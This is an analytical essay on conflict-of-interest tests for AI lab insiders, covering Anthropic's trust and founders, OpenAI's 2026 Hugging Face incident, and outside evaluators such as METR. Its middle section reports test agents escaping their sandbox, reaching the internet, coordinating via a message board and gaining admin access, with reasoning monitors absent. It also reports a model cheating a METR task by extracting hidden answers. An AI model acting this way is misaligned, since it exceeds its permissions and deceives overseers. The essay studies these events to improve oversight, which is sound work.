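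The trust's share has no expiry date, but it carries no vote on other matters. The AI commentator Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by people who worked on the trust and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes an earlier safeguard of this kind. It required a supermajority of stockholders, and the size of that supermajority was to grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

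An override is a sensible precaution against reckless or incompetent trustees. But founders and employees own shares, while the trustees are supposed to have no financial stake. If the trustees replaced directors to stop a profitable release, the people who could overrule them would be losing money from the delay.

The trust's majority also depends on filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, a pseudonymous writer, 2026) listed the directors in early October 2026. The trust had elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred shareholders had elected.

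Under the rules at that time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. For example, he would have decided the matter if the trust's three directors had voted against a release and the other three had voted for it. Each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. If such a stake counted as a conflict, Amodei could never break a tie over a major model, so the rule presumably covers narrower interests, such as a contract with another company he owns.

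### The charities' votes

Dario Amodei also votes shares that he doesn't own. Among the filing's exhibits, Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that give Amodei the votes of two charities holding Anthropic stock. The charities keep the shares' financial value but can't take back the votes if they disagree with him.

These votes make little difference while the founders act together, because the Class F share outvotes everyone else. They could matter if the founders were deadlocked and that share had to follow the Class A votes, assuming the charities' shares are counted in the Class A votes. They would also matter more after the Class F share disappeared.

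A lab that copied the tax test would leave the charities off its list, because under the regulation other charities are not disqualified persons. That would do little harm here, since Dario Amodei casts their votes and is already on the list. But the lab would still need to record who owns the shares. A charity with $1 billion of Anthropic stock would lose $50 million if a delay cut the share price by 5 percent. Because Amodei casts its votes, the charity can do little to act on that strong financial interest, and he gains influence without a larger financial interest of his own.

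### The founders

A list of directors would include two of the seven founders. A list of officers would add some of the others, probably including Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. Both lists could omit a founder who leads a research team but doesn't make company policy, even though that founder helps decide how to cast 50.1 percent of the general vote.

The tax test would cover all seven founders. The Treasury lists seven facts that suggest influence, and one is having founded the organisation, however long ago. That alone might not be enough for a founder who was no longer closely involved, but the founders' shared control of the LLC is strong additional evidence. If the LLC decides by simple majority, four founders who together own well under a tenth of Anthropic's shares can direct most of the general vote.

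The test is harder to apply to the LLC itself. US tax law normally treats this kind of company as a partnership, and the 35 percent rule measures a partnership by its profits. The Class F share pays no profits, so the LLC may have no profits for the rule to measure. The Treasury's separate fact, that disqualified persons control an organisation without shares, fits better because the founders are the LLC's only members.

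A founder's financial interest is easy to see. If a six-month delay took 5 percent off the share price, each founder would lose about $1 billion on paper. By comparison, Dario Amodei's pay for 2025 was nearly $18 million, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of a Reuters story.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, which would reduce the loss from the same delay to about $200 million if they kept the rest. Lichtenberg notes that the Class F share would let them keep their influence even if they gave away 98 percent. The pledge could therefore separate their influence from most of their financial interest, which is the purpose of a conflict rule, but only after they hand over the shares. Until then, a founder who cares about the charities that will receive the shares has an unselfish reason to want a high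 share price.

Anthropic defends founder control by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A reasonable argument for this is that investors who wanted faster releases couldn't vote out the founders' directors, so the founders would be freer to delay a dangerous model. The founders' votes would also protect them if they released one too early.

Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta, which owns Facebook and develops its own AI models. He is its chief executive and controls more than half of its votes with less than 15 percent of its shares, according to a report by the journalist Cory Weinberg. A test based on influence adds nothing in his case, because any list of officers would include him. At Anthropic, seven people share that kind of control over the general vote, and most of them aren't on the board.

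Zuckerberg is easy to identify as an insider, but Meta's other shareholders still can't outvote him on ordinary matters, and Meta has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust. Anthropic's founders are harder to find on a conventional list of insiders, but they don't elect most of the board.

### The trustees

The trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic sold its shares.

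The trustees wouldn't be on a list of directors or officers, and the tax test wouldn't include them automatically, because they don't vote on Anthropic's board. The Treasury's seven facts don't include the power to choose directors, probably because many charities either have members who vote or let the board choose its own successors. The regulation's nearest example is a charity member who isn't a disqualified person because every other member has the same vote. Four people who elect most of a board are in a very different position, and the IRS could count that power as a relevant fact. A lab adapting the test should add the power to choose directors to its list of facts.

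The trustees also influence decisions more directly. Weinberg reports, from an unnamed source, that they often attend board meetings and advise on safety and policy. Before the share sale, according to loops, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The trust could then try to stop these actions through its directors.

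Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". When it announced Bernanke's appointment, it said that trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no equity in the company (Anthropic, 2026). Lichtenberg reports that they may not hold its stock directly. That wording would allow shares held through a fund, but the sums are likely to be small. If a trustee had $2 million in an index fund and Anthropic made up 2 percent of it, a 5 percent fall in Anthropic's shares would cost the trustee $2,000.

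Until the October filing, outsiders had little way to check the details. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, called the trust opaque because it could block important decisions under undisclosed rules. Four days later, Anthropic published the trust agreement as an exhibit to the filing.

Trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to Weinberg's source. The payment isn't in shares, so a delayed model wouldn't reduce it. A trustee might still want to keep the position, which has one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. The existing trustees appoint and renew trustees by majority vote, so a trustee who annoys Anthropic's executives can stay without their votes.

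The trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint a new trustee, and Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on that committee. The notice doesn't give her a veto, but she could object before the trustees vote. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that one shareholder or group controls, which allows their executives to serve on the nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board.

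A trustee who owns no shares can still have other interests in the company. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into a Public Benefit Fund that will donate to philanthropic organisations. If the large health charity that Shah runs applied to the fund, he would have an interest in the fund's decision and, less directly, in Anthropic's share price. He could recuse himself from anything concerning the grant, but that wouldn't remove his interest in the share price. There is no public sign that the charity has applied.

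Past employment can create loyalties too. Shah was a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. This connection isn't a financial interest, so Shah can still be called financially disinterested. The tax test's five-year lookback wouldn't cover it either, because that period applies only to past influence over the organisation in question. The connection is weak evidence of bias, since people who know each other from charity work often disagree.

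The lookback period is more useful in the case of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. He became a trustee in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who might soon want a job from the executives has a reason not to antagonise them. Nothing public suggests that this affected Cuéllar's decisions, and experience as a trustee could make him a better executive.

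If section 4958 applied and trustees counted as disqualified persons, he would remain one until August 2031 because of his time on the trust. He also couldn't use the exemption for a person's first contract, because he would already have been an insider when he signed it, so any excessive pay would be taxable from the start. But a fair salary would pass the tax test, even if the prospect of it had made a trustee less critical for months. A two-year wait between serving as a trustee and joining the company would address that risk more directly, but it would deter some good candidates for both jobs.

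Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT still looks like a body for good governance instead of one for AI safety. The current trustees' careers support that view, although Stubbs also advises the US government on defence and technology. A trustee with no conflicts may still have trouble recognising a dangerous release. In October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell, so it also had no founders or employees.

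### Karnofsky's job and marriage

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 with the common title "member of technical staff". *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported the appointment a month later, which Anthropic had not announced. He had been on OpenAI's board until 2021 as part of the arrangement for Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant.

A spokesperson confirmed that he was working on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for catastrophic risks, and on safety planning for highly advanced AI. He reported to Kaplan, not to his wife or her brother. As Mathews and Goldman report it, the spokesperson mentioned no recusal or other safeguard beyond that reporting line. His duties may have changed since.

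The reporting line helps because neither relative had to judge his work directly. But Kaplan is also a co-founder and shares control of the Founder LLC with both of them. Kaplan may find it awkward to give a poor performance review to a man who is married to one co-founder and is the brother-in-law of another.

If Karnofsky drafts a change to the policy today, his brother-in-law helps decide whether to propose it, and his wife chairs the board that votes on it. If the change relaxed a rule that would delay a model by three months, a director who wanted to keep the rule would have to argue against the chair's husband in front of her.

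Daniela Amodei's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price, so a delay that reduced the price by 5 percent would cost her and Karnofsky's household about $1 billion on paper. Karnofsky's job title doesn't show this interest. Even if he owned no shares himself, his household would have more money riding on a quick release than almost anyone else's at the company.

He would count twice under the tax test, once as Daniela Amodei's husband and again as the husband of Dario Amodei's sister. Nobody would have to prove that he influences Anthropic, which matters because the evidence would be open to dispute. He helps write a policy that others approve, and on the public record he controls no substantial budget and manages no large part of the company. Under the court's reasoning in the case of Gary Prince, the acquisitions director, he would probably not be an executive officer either.

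The family rule is crude, however, because it covers even a founder's adult daughter who has nothing to do with AI. A better rule would have the lab use family ties to identify people whose work needs checking, and then examine what they do. Karnofsky's work on the scaling policy would then need further attention, but the daughter would not.

There are good reasons to want Karnofsky in the job. He has worked on AI risk for years, and his access to the chief executive could help a safety concern reach the top quickly. His wife's wealth might matter less to him than the risk of a catastrophe, especially as she has pledged to give most of it away. But people outside the family can't easily tell whether a relaxed rule reflects his judgement or the household's interests.

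Anthropic could keep his expertise without relying on that. Someone with no family connection could have the final say on his drafts, and Daniela Amodei could leave the room when the board votes on them. The four directors the trust elected could then decide under less pressure. Dario Amodei would be harder to replace, because proposing changes to the policy is part of his job.

### What a listed company must disclose

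Securities law gives investors some information about family ties. Item 404 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-K requires a listed company to describe transactions of more than $120,000 in which a "related person" has a material interest. Related persons are directors, nominees for director, executive officers, holders of more than 5 percent of a class of voting shares, and the immediate family of any of these. The company must give the person's name, their connection to the company and the value of the transaction.

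Employment counts as a transaction, so if Anthropic pays Karnofsky more than $120,000 a year, it must disclose his job and pay while his wife is a director. Unlike the tax test's list of relatives, the SEC's includes parents-in-law, a spouse's siblings, and anyone who shares the related person's home, apart from tenants and employees. An unmarried partner of a director would count only if they lived together.

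Founders without a board seat are less certain to count as related persons. The Founder LLC is a related person because it holds all the shares in a voting class. Each of its members may be one too, depending on whether securities lawyers treat that member as an owner of the LLC's votes. The same question applies to the trustees, because the trust holds all of Class T.

Nasdaq also requires the audit committee, or another independent body of the board, to review related-party transactions for conflicts of interest. The exemption that let Daniela Amodei join the nominating committee doesn't remove this requirement, so independent directors should review her husband's employment, including whether his pay is reasonable.

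But both rules focus on financial transactions. Anthropic could satisfy Item 404 by reporting that it employs the president's husband and how much it paid him, without saying that he helps write its safety rules. If it moved him from the scaling policy to recruitment at the same salary, the required disclosure might not change, even though he would have much less influence over safety decisions. If he worked on the policy unpaid, Anthropic might have no transaction to report.

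The disclosures also cover a shorter period than the tax test does. An annual disclosure ordinarily goes back to the start of the last financial year, while a company selling shares to the public for the first time must go back two years further. Neither disclosure would show a trustee's decision to support a director, or a founder's request to speed up a release, unless the company also did business with that person.

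## Employees below the executive level: the 2026 Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious activity to the same kind of test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Nothing suggests that they were directors, founders or relatives of either, but the break-in might not have happened if they had given different advice.

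The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it didn't plan to release. OpenAI turned off some of the usual safeguards because they would have hidden what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately, without access to the internet.

### The decisions and their dates

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The launch dates of 10 and 11 July come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluator.

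| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who took it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Let the evaluation continue after an alert | On-call staff advised it; no approver named |
| 5 July | Take a compromised internal server offline | Security staff |
| 7 July | Restart cybersecurity evaluations | Not stated |
| 10 and 11 July | Launch more agents | Not stated |
| 19 July | Start stopping the evaluation | Incident responders |
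| 25 July | Stop all training and use of the research model | Not stated |

The first warning came in late May, before any of these decisions, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* treats this as the moment when OpenAI knew about the problem. But the team's knowledge doesn't show that anyone with the power to act knew, and OpenAI hasn't said whom the team told.

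On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders linked the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using an internal server to exchange messages and move through the network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that they "determined" this. If the staff only gave advice, someone else may have made the decision.

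A week later the agents' activity crashed the server. Security staff investigated on 5 July and found that the agents had gained administrator access. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server, and the evaluations restarted on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point. The responders had found the board eight days before the server investigation, so the people handling the second incident seem to have lacked information that colleagues already had. An OpenAI employee quoted by Not For Private Gain said "related incidents have been happening for a while".

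By 8 July the agents were back on the internet. METR found that OpenAI launched further sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face. Each launch was another chance for OpenAI to hold back, but the published accounts don't show whether a person approved it or it started on a schedule.

Responders did stop the evaluation after another alert on 19 July. They began stopping it about five and a half hours later, before connecting the activity to Hugging Face. So staff at that level could stop a test in practice, at least by then. Teams later reported regularly to executives, who presumably approved the wider shutdown on 25 July.

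### The missing monitors

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of the company's frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

OpenAI later ran its current monitors on records of the incident and found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, puts the warning at more than 30 hours. This is good evidence that monitoring would have helped, but OpenAI had improved the monitors with hindsight, and the July version might have done worse.

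It's unclear who decided to leave the evaluations unmonitored, or whether anyone did. OpenAI says it had concentrated on monitoring coding agents and paid less attention to research work. Someone may have considered extending the monitors and rejected the idea because of the cost, or nobody may have considered it. If nobody did, a conflict-of-interest rule would have no decision-maker to apply to, even though the gap affected safety as much as a deliberate choice would have.

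### What is not known about the approvals

Some of these decisions may have come from people much more senior than the on-call staff. Employees told The New York Times that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, make many of the daily security decisions, while Altman is not closely involved. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the story, repeats this but doesn't show that Brockman or Stuckey knew about the June alert or approved the restart on 7 July.

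METR's report is strong evidence of what the agents did, but because its scope and records were limited, it contains little about which people let them continue. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. OpenAI set the scope and excluded its own investigation process. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. METR says that the review period formally began on 26 June, but that nearly all the records it read dated from 7 July or later.

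OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the earlier rules left some doubt. If so, a lab in OpenAI's position would have trouble listing its insiders under any definition, because it hadn't settled who was entitled to make some of its most important decisions.

### The responder and the evaluation lead

In law, the tax test would depend on whether these employees had substantial influence over the OpenAI Foundation, and there is no sign that they did. It is more useful to treat OpenAI as a single organisation and apply the same factors to their jobs.

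Suppose an on-call engineer reports to a security manager, who reports to the chief information security officer. She earns too much to be excluded as a lower-paid employee, so her status depends on all the facts. She controls no large budget and runs no large part of the company. Her supervisor is probably not a disqualified person, which also counts against her having influence. She would almost certainly not be a disqualified person, even if her advice on one Saturday in June let a dangerous evaluation continue.

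The person who restarted the evaluations might be harder to classify. If that person headed a small evaluation team, the closest comparison is the university department chair in the Treasury's examples, whose department was too small to make him an insider. An evaluation team may also account for a tiny fraction of a lab's staff and spending. But its size is a poor guide to how much harm its tests can do, since this one launched tens of thousands of agents.

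If the chief information security officer approved the restart, the case for influence is stronger. He runs a distinct part of the company, and employees say he shares many security decisions with the president. He could still argue that security accounts for a small share of OpenAI's activities and expenses. The result under the Treasury's factors would then depend partly on the lab's security spending, so a lab that underfunded its security team would have a better argument for leaving the team's head off the list.

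The responder's influence is also brief. Suppose a lab has 30 engineers who take week-long turns on call, and half of them are replaced over five years. If the lab applied the tax test's lookback period and counted everyone who had been on call, it would list 45 people, most of whom had never handled a serious alert. That list would be little use for deciding whose conflicts to examine. The lab needs to know who is on call when a serious alert arrives and whether that person can stop the test.

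For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects these employees to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the default was to let the evaluation continue unless the staff on call found a reason to stop it. The new rule gives a junior engineer more influence, but none of the facts the Treasury lists would reflect this, because her title, budget and supervisor stay the same.

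### Computing as a measure of influence

A research lead who allocates computing power is much more likely to count as an insider. Control of a substantial part of the budget is evidence of influence, and a manager at a frontier lab can have that control without the authority to approve large payments.

A lab might rent 100,000 AI chips at $2 an hour each and let a research lead decide which projects use 20,000 of them for the next six months. At the rental price, she is allocating about $175 million of computing. But the finance department may record her budget as $2 million for software and travel, because the company signed the chip contracts centrally and pays the bill whichever team uses the machines. A test based on recorded budgets would treat her like the department chair, although her position is closer to that of the law school dean, who is an insider.

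Computing is often the better measure because the money is already committed. A lab with a ten-year cloud contract can't save much by leaving chips idle, so the practical question is who gets to use them. A team that is short of computing may have the money to rent chips elsewhere, but security rules may forbid it from moving an unreleased model to another company's machines.

Whether the research lead counts as an insider can depend on how the lab does the calculation. Suppose she controls 20 percent of the lab's computing, and computing makes up half of its total costs. She then controls only 10 percent of the costs. With a 15 percent threshold, like the one the IRS rejected, she would be an insider based on her share of computing but not on her share of costs. Both figures are only approximate measures of her influence, because a chip assigned to a vital training run matters more than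 one assigned to routine work.

Computing power also determines how much safety work a lab can do. After the break-in, OpenAI said it was putting significantly more computing power into monitoring models' reasoning. METR estimates that its brief investigation used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Someone who rations computing power can therefore limit how thoroughly colleagues test a model without refusing a test. Labs can check this kind of influence fairly easily because the systems that assign chips normally record which team used them.

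But a measure based on computing allocation would still miss the on-call engineer, who allocates none but can halt a test that uses a great deal. It could also include a manager who assigns thousands of chips to a harmless product. A large allocation is a reason to look more closely at someone's work, but it doesn't prove that the person affects safety decisions.

### Shares and the revenue factor

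Labs typically give employees their shares in instalments over several years. While a company is private, employees can usually sell only when it allows a sale, at a price that depends on what investors think it is worth. A delayed model could lower that price or postpone the sale. Once the company is listed, employees can sell on the stock market, often after a waiting period.

A hypothetical engineer with 40,000 Anthropic shares would have $3.3 million in stock at the offering price of $83, and a delay that lowered the price by 5 percent would cost her $166,000. A hypothetical employee with 0.001 percent of OpenAI would have had about $8.5 million in shares at its May valuation of $852 billion, and would have lost $426,000 from a 5 percent fall.

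The Treasury's factor on revenue-based pay doesn't cover an engineer's interest in her lab's shares, because it requires the person to control the revenue. The value of the shares depends on what investors expect from the whole business, and one engineer controls very little of that business. She would fall outside the factor even if shares made up nine-tenths of her pay. A product manager who received 5 percent of the sales of a product she ran would be much closer to meeting it.

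An engineer's shares alone wouldn't make her an insider, just as a bonus didn't make the radiologist one in the Treasury's example. For a safety decision, a lab would also need to know whether she had any power to delay a warning.

Neither OpenAI's account nor METR's gives any sign that money influenced the decisions in June and July. Pausing one evaluation for a few days would hardly have changed OpenAI's value, whereas the break-in led the company to delay its largest planned training run. An employee with $8.5 million in shares who understood the danger would have had a financial reason to stop the test. More likely, the responders didn't understand the danger. Models are supposed to hack software in ExploitGym, so signs of hacking may have looked like the test working as intended.

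### Pressure to meet a deadline

The evidence of schedule pressure is better. Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times story. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

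Reporters saw the emails, so this is stronger evidence than a recollection. It also suggests that executives helped set the conditions in which junior staff later worked. An engineer who knows that her company's leaders want tests finished quickly may hesitate to stop one, even if nobody orders her to keep it running.

The emails were sent months before the decisions in June and July, and no published message connects them to the alert on 27 June, so they don't explain those decisions. The research model that did most of the hacking wasn't intended for release and had no launch deadline, but OpenAI may still have wanted quick results for use in later models. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by 杨 said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

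### The October firings

Fear of dismissal can also affect a safety decision. In October 2026, news organisations reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI disputes this and says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information.

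Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the three researchers' personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who took part in METR's investigation. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. The disappearing messages make it harder for either side to prove its case, because the deleted texts might have shown whether there was a leak.

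Koch (2026) gives more details in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with two co-authors who also support AI whistleblowers. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the break-in. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". If that is accurate, it supports the researchers' explanation, but it could also describe a genuine concern about leaks.

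On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared and whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also complained that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter hadn't mentioned the two employees who warned executives about monitoring.

The firings can't explain the decisions that led to the break-in, because they happened months afterwards. At most, they are weak evidence about how safe employees felt in June. They could have a larger effect on how employees respond to the next alert, because an engineer who thinks OpenAI fired the researchers for speaking up may keep quiet, whether or not she is right.

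Dismissal can also cost an employee far more than a delay would. Suppose she has $3 million in unvested shares that she would lose if the company fired her. A 5 percent fall in the share price would cost her $150,000, but being fired would cost her all $3 million and her salary. If her manager wants a test to continue, she could worry more about annoying him than about the share price.

The tax test was designed for people who can use their power over an organisation for their own benefit, whereas an employee in this position is vulnerable to the organisation's power over them. Balesni says he worked with OpenAI's executives and board on a commitment among AI companies to keep models' reasoning comprehensible. He evidently had some influence, but the company could end it by dismissing him, and a list of insiders would not have protected him. A rule requiring responders to pause when in doubt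 gives an employee some protection, because she can cite it when a manager asks why she stopped the test.

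## Outside evaluators, auditors and other contractors

Outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, need access to a lab's models for much of their work. The lab can withdraw that access, though it can't fire an evaluator's staff. The tax test would rarely count an evaluator as an insider, because the Treasury considers contractors who only give professional advice unlikely to have influence.

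### How outside findings reach a release decision

Evaluators often test a model in the weeks before its release. METR (2026) did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, with access to the model's raw written reasoning. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how it treated cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted such attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI and other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

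OpenAI set Sol's official risk levels itself. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 13 days after METR's summary, places Sol below the High threshold for self-improvement, a lower threshold than Critical. METR's published conclusion was compatible with that claim but didn't confirm it.

Evaluators also check a lab's own arguments and defences. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR published a review (METR, 2026). METR's *Updates* describes two exercises, first at Anthropic and later at OpenAI, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the lab's internal agents and found new vulnerabilities. Such findings can lead a lab to fix something, but they don't give the evaluator a vote on a release.

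Evaluators usually have little time. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen notes that SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with early versions of GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute received a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch. Evaluators can ask for more time, but only the lab can postpone the launch.

### When advice settles the decision

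The provision on eCFR covers advisers who have no authority to make decisions and gain only their customary fees. METR seems to fit this description better than the accountant in the Treasury's museum example, because METR doesn't charge labs for evaluations. If METR is a charity under section 501(c)(3), the regulation would not treat it as a disqualified person, however much influence it had.

Excluding advisers makes sense when someone else weighs their advice before deciding, but less sense when a lab has promised to act on a test result. Suppose a lab promises to hold back any model with a time horizon above 100 hours until it has added new safeguards, which takes three months. An evaluator then gets results like Sol's. If she counts cheating as failure, the model scores 11 hours and the lab can release it. If she counts cheating as success, the model scores 270 hours and the lab has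 to wait. Her choice of method determines whether the release is delayed, even though executives wrote the rule and sign the approval.

The evaluator would still look like an adviser under the tax test, because she has no formal authority. She has more influence at a lab that follows its safety rules strictly than at one that treats them as guidance.

The Treasury counts two outside companies as insiders, the bingo operator and the hospital manager, and each runs a large part of its charity's work. An evaluator runs nothing for the lab, and her fee may be a tiny part of its spending. Like the university's small ethics office, she could stop important work without any of the seven facts that point to influence applying to her.

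Even an evaluator with no shares in the lab can have an interest in the result, because she may want the lab to invite her back.

### METR's payment and access

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier labs or at their direction. It used to be open to gifts from individual lab employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding, according to *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. Barnes, METR's founder, listed these gifts among its conflicting incentives, along with free use of labs' models.

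METR still accepts that free use, for its own research as well as for evaluations. If a lab stopped providing it, METR could pay for access to the lab's public models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR carried out without the developers. But METR can buy access to an unreleased model only from the lab that made it, and the lab can refuse.

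METR has described how this dependence affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without the public knowing. METR acknowledged that its need for "strong working relationships" with the companies influenced this arrangement and made it slower to contest redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

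Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is ordinary good editing. Avoiding comparisons matters more, because directors might want to know if their lab had the worst monitoring of the four. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these choices is a reason to trust it. But outsiders can't tell what an evaluator that didn't need the labs' goodwill would have reported differently.

The four companies had no right to approve that report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary. METR said it had changed no conclusions as a result. It also said that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

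In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the SSC and two other safety bodies that OpenAI might use its October 2026 firings to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing evaluators' access. They asked OpenAI to honour Altman's public commitment of 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's.

Later that month, METR published the results of its exercise at OpenAI, including the vulnerabilities. This is some evidence that the relationship continued, although the testing may have happened before the firings. A commitment from the chief executive is also weaker protection than a contract, because he can withdraw it after a report he dislikes.

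### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created to test AI models. When OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, it reported a score of 25.2 percent, against a previous best of 2 percent. OpenAI had also funded the benchmark. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post, pointed out that nobody had disclosed this publicly before the day of the announcement. The first four versions of Epoch AI's paper didn't mention OpenAI's support.

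The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* attributes the silence to a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI had access to much of the material, but not all of it, and had promised only verbally not to train models on the problems. Most of the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems reportedly believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

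Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately. But he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on a separate set of problems, which Epoch AI was still preparing. Because of the funding, readers who took FrontierMath for an independent test had less reason to trust the score than they thought, though the funding doesn't show that the score was wrong.

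Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that even when it announced its partnership with OpenAI, it hadn't explained who owned the data or who could see it. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding before they took part. By then OpenAI had commissioned more problems, so Epoch AI also had a reason to keep it satisfied as a continuing customer.

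The tax test would probably not make Epoch AI an insider at OpenAI. Even if writing mathematics problems does not count as professional advice, Epoch AI ran no part of OpenAI and controlled none of its budget. The test also would not have helped the mathematicians or the readers, who needed to know about OpenAI's influence over Epoch AI. A public statement of who had paid and who could see the answers would have given them that information.

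A benchmark like this mostly affects a lab's reputation, so the lab wants a high score. On a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, the lab has a reason to want a low score, because a high one could delay the model's release. With advance access to the questions, the lab could train a model to solve the mathematics problems, or to refuse the particular weapons questions on the test while leaving similar knowledge intact.

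### Zico Kolter and Gray Swan

Kolter, who chairs the SSC, co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests and protects AI models, and is its chief scientist, according to Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security*. OpenAI disclosed the connection when he joined its board in 2024, describing him as Gray Swan's chief technical adviser.

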